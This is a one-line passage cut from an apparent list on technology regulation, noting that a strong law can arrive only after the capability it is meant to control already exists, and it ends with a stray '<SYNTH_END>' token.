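- a strong law that starts after the capability it is meant to control has arrived.
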